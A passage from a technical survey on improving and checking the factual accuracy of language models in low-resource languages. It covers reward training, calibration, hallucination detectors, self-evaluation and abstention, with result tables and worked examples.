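Von Rad and colleagues compared DCO with a direct reward for correct answers. Their training data contained 56,324 facts as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. The model answered each question eight times in every language, and a training method called GRPO made answers like those in the higher-scoring rounds more likely. A correct option earned 1 point, a wrong option earned 0, and an answer that matched none of the options lost half a point. A round with correct answers in all 12 languages earned an extra point.

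The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's original accuracy and the change in points from each method. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy correct answers, and CM-Align uses the model's English answers as a guide. The low-resource languages are Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili.

| Method | Options, high-resource | Options, low-resource | Written answers, trained languages | Written answers, new languages |
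|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.2% | 42.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +5.8 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.8 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +3.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

All four methods improved accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but only DCO narrowed the gap between high- and low-resource languages, and it did so slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3 points. GRPO widened the gap to 13.7 points. On written answers, which are closer to biography writing, GRPO helped most and DCO did not help. In OLMo-2, CM-Align worked best on written answers, with a gain of 11.8 points in the trained languages. A model whose knowledge is mostly in English may benefit more from using English as its guide.

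GRPO's gains came with a small drop in Qwen2.5's accuracy on a broader knowledge test, averaging 0.6 points in high-resource languages and 2.1 in low-resource ones. The high-resource average includes English, so it doesn't show whether accuracy in English itself fell.

The reward also encourages guessing over caution, because "I don't know" matches none of the options and loses half a point, while a wrong guess loses nothing.

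Preference training for chat models usually aims at more than factual precision. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports that training Aya 23 8B on preferred answers in 23 languages improved the model, and that the benefit spread to languages outside the training data. But people can prefer an answer for its style or helpfulness, so the improvement is not evidence of fewer factual errors. None of these experiments rewarded the factual precision of long texts in a low-resource language.

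### Detecting errors from internal states and repeated answers

Further training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on high-resource languages made models much more confident in low-resource ones, with little or no gain in accuracy. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence by training the model to give the correct token, for example, 90% of the probability instead of 100%.

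Researchers can look for likely errors in two ways. An internal-state detector is a small program that reads the numbers inside the model while it answers. It is trained on answers labelled right or wrong to recognise patterns that tend to accompany errors. A sampling detector needs only the model's output. It runs the same question through the model several times and measures how much the answers differ.

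Semantic entropy is one such measure. It groups answers with the same meaning, adds up the probability p of each group and calculates

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

If all the answers agree, the entropy H is 0. If the answers fall into three groups with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is about 1.03, a sign that the model is unsure. H is also 0 when the model repeats the same mistake every time, so sampling cannot detect such mistakes.

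*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested both approaches on two LLaMA and two Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions asked for capitals, official languages, and the countries where places are located. The next table gives the averages for capitals. The detection score is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

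| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Detection with internal states | 79% | 75% | 71% | 74% | 70% |

The models lost almost two thirds of their correct answers in Bengali, but the detector kept 24 of its 29 points above chance. The models' internal states therefore still indicated which answers were likely to be wrong, even when the models could not produce the right ones.

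Detection declined more on exam questions. For humanities questions in Bengali, accuracy fell from 66% to 42% and detection from 79% to 62%, so the detector lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The result for capitals may also depend on the narrow set of questions, because a detector could learn to recognise well-known places instead of the model's uncertainty.

Internal-state detectors worked better than sampling in every language, but they need labelled answers in the language they will check. A detector trained only on English scored between about 52% and 56% on capitals in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, hardly better than guessing. Training one detector on all five languages restored most of the lost performance. For a language like Javanese, someone would first have to collect and label the answers. Sampling avoids this work, but the model must answer each question several times.

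### Asking a model to check its own answer

A third option is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The system compares the scores that the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word and turns the difference into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of True − score of False)))

When a model checks its own answer, the question, the answer and the instruction to check can each be in a different language. Most studies change all three languages together, but Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) changed them separately in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Aya-Expanse, LLaMA and Qwen models, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered 960 questions from each of three collections in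 all 36 combinations of question and answer language. It then checked every answer in all six languages.

The question language had by far the largest effect on accuracy in exam questions. The models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, while changing the requested answer language changed the score by only 2.6 points. Poor translations probably exaggerate the 19.8-point gap, since reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of 24 Hindi exam items. The answer language mattered less partly because the program scored only the letter of the chosen option. In trivia questions with free answers, the question language and the answer language both had a large effect.

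Models were better at separating right from wrong answers in the two free-answer collections when the answer was in the same language as the question or the checking instruction, with AUROC rising by about 2 to 3 points. Changing only the checking language moved the average by at most 2 points, though the confidence given to a single answer could change completely. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

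Confidence values can rank answers well and still be inaccurate. In the free-answer collections, AUROC averaged about 80% to 82%, but the stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 27 to 29 points on average. So a rule such as "leave out every claim below 80% confidence" would not guarantee that 80% of the remaining claims were true. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold accepts different shares of the same items in different languages, and that translating the inputs reduces the difference. The paper studied decision-making interfaces, not factual texts, but developers of a system that withholds doubtful claims would also need to test its threshold in every language.

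Scoring can also distort these comparisons. When Yeom and colleagues used a language model to judge the exam answers, the gap between English and Hindi questions appeared to be only 3.8 points. Human reviewers found that the model was accepting many wrong answers.

### Declining to answer

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a model to check its own answers and decide when to abstain. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then comments on its answer in three other languages related to the question's language, for example by grammar or geography. Finally, it reads the comments and abstains if it judges the answer to be false.

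The table shows abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. Aya-13B is an early Aya model, and GPT-4 is a closed model. The low-resource group is seven South Asian languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali.

| Language of the comments | Aya-13B, high-resource | Aya-13B, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
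| Same as the question | 51.2% | 55.1% | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| English | 61.1% | 59.9% | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Random languages | 54.0% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Related languages | 63.1% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Comments in related languages worked best in the low-resource group for both models. Asking a model for a confidence value was much less useful there, because the model gave nearly every answer the same number, such as 0.8.

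Abstain accuracy can make a poor system look good. If a model can correctly answer only 30% of the questions, refusing all of them gives an abstain accuracy of 70%, higher than Aya-13B's best result. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of correct answers the model still gives. *CausalAbstain* (2025) developed the approach further, again with Aya-13B and multiple-choice questions.

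*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) compared a model's answers across languages and let it abstain when the answers did not agree well enough. Accuracy improved by 71.2% in Bengali and 15.5% in English, which are presumably relative gains, not percentage points. Disagreement between languages is a useful warning sign, but a wrong answer that spreads from English to other languages would pass the test.

Adapting a model to a language can also make it too cautious in that language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution, language adaptation seemed to make models abstain more often in the target language. They recognised more of the unsolvable problems but also rejected more of the solvable ones. The pattern may differ for factual questions.

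### The cost of withholding claims in short texts

In a biography, a system would withhold individual claims instead of the whole answer. A hypothetical detector might have two settings: a lenient one that removes 70% of the wrong facts and 20% of the correct ones, and a strict one that removes 90% of the wrong facts and 50% of the correct ones. Together, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 79%, the same as in the English test on capitals. The table applies these rates to the average biographies that Chataigner and colleagues collected with prompts in the target language.

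| | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, everything kept | 59 | 23 | 72% |
| English, lenient | 47 | 7 | 87% |
| English, strict | 30 | 2 | 93% |
| Low-resource, everything kept | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| Low-resource, lenient | 13 | 5 | 70% |
| Low-resource, strict | 8 | 2 | 82% |

The lenient setting would make low-resource biographies almost as precise as unfiltered English ones, but it would remove three correct facts. The strict setting would make them more precise than unfiltered English biographies but leave only eight correct facts, while English biographies would keep 30. The detector is equally good for both sets of biographies, so the difference comes entirely from how much the model wrote and how much of it was wrong.

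These figures are probably optimistic. The experiments tested the detectors on answers containing a single fact, and Amit and colleagues found that a model's probabilities often don't distinguish right items from wrong ones within a long answer.

The length penalty in the FActScore software can lower a biography's score even when its precision improves. Suppose a biography has 12 facts, 6 of them correct, and scores 50%. If the detector removes four wrong facts and one correct one, precision rises to 5 out of 7, or 71%. But the text now has fewer than ten facts, so the program multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/7), or 0.65, which lowers it to 47%.
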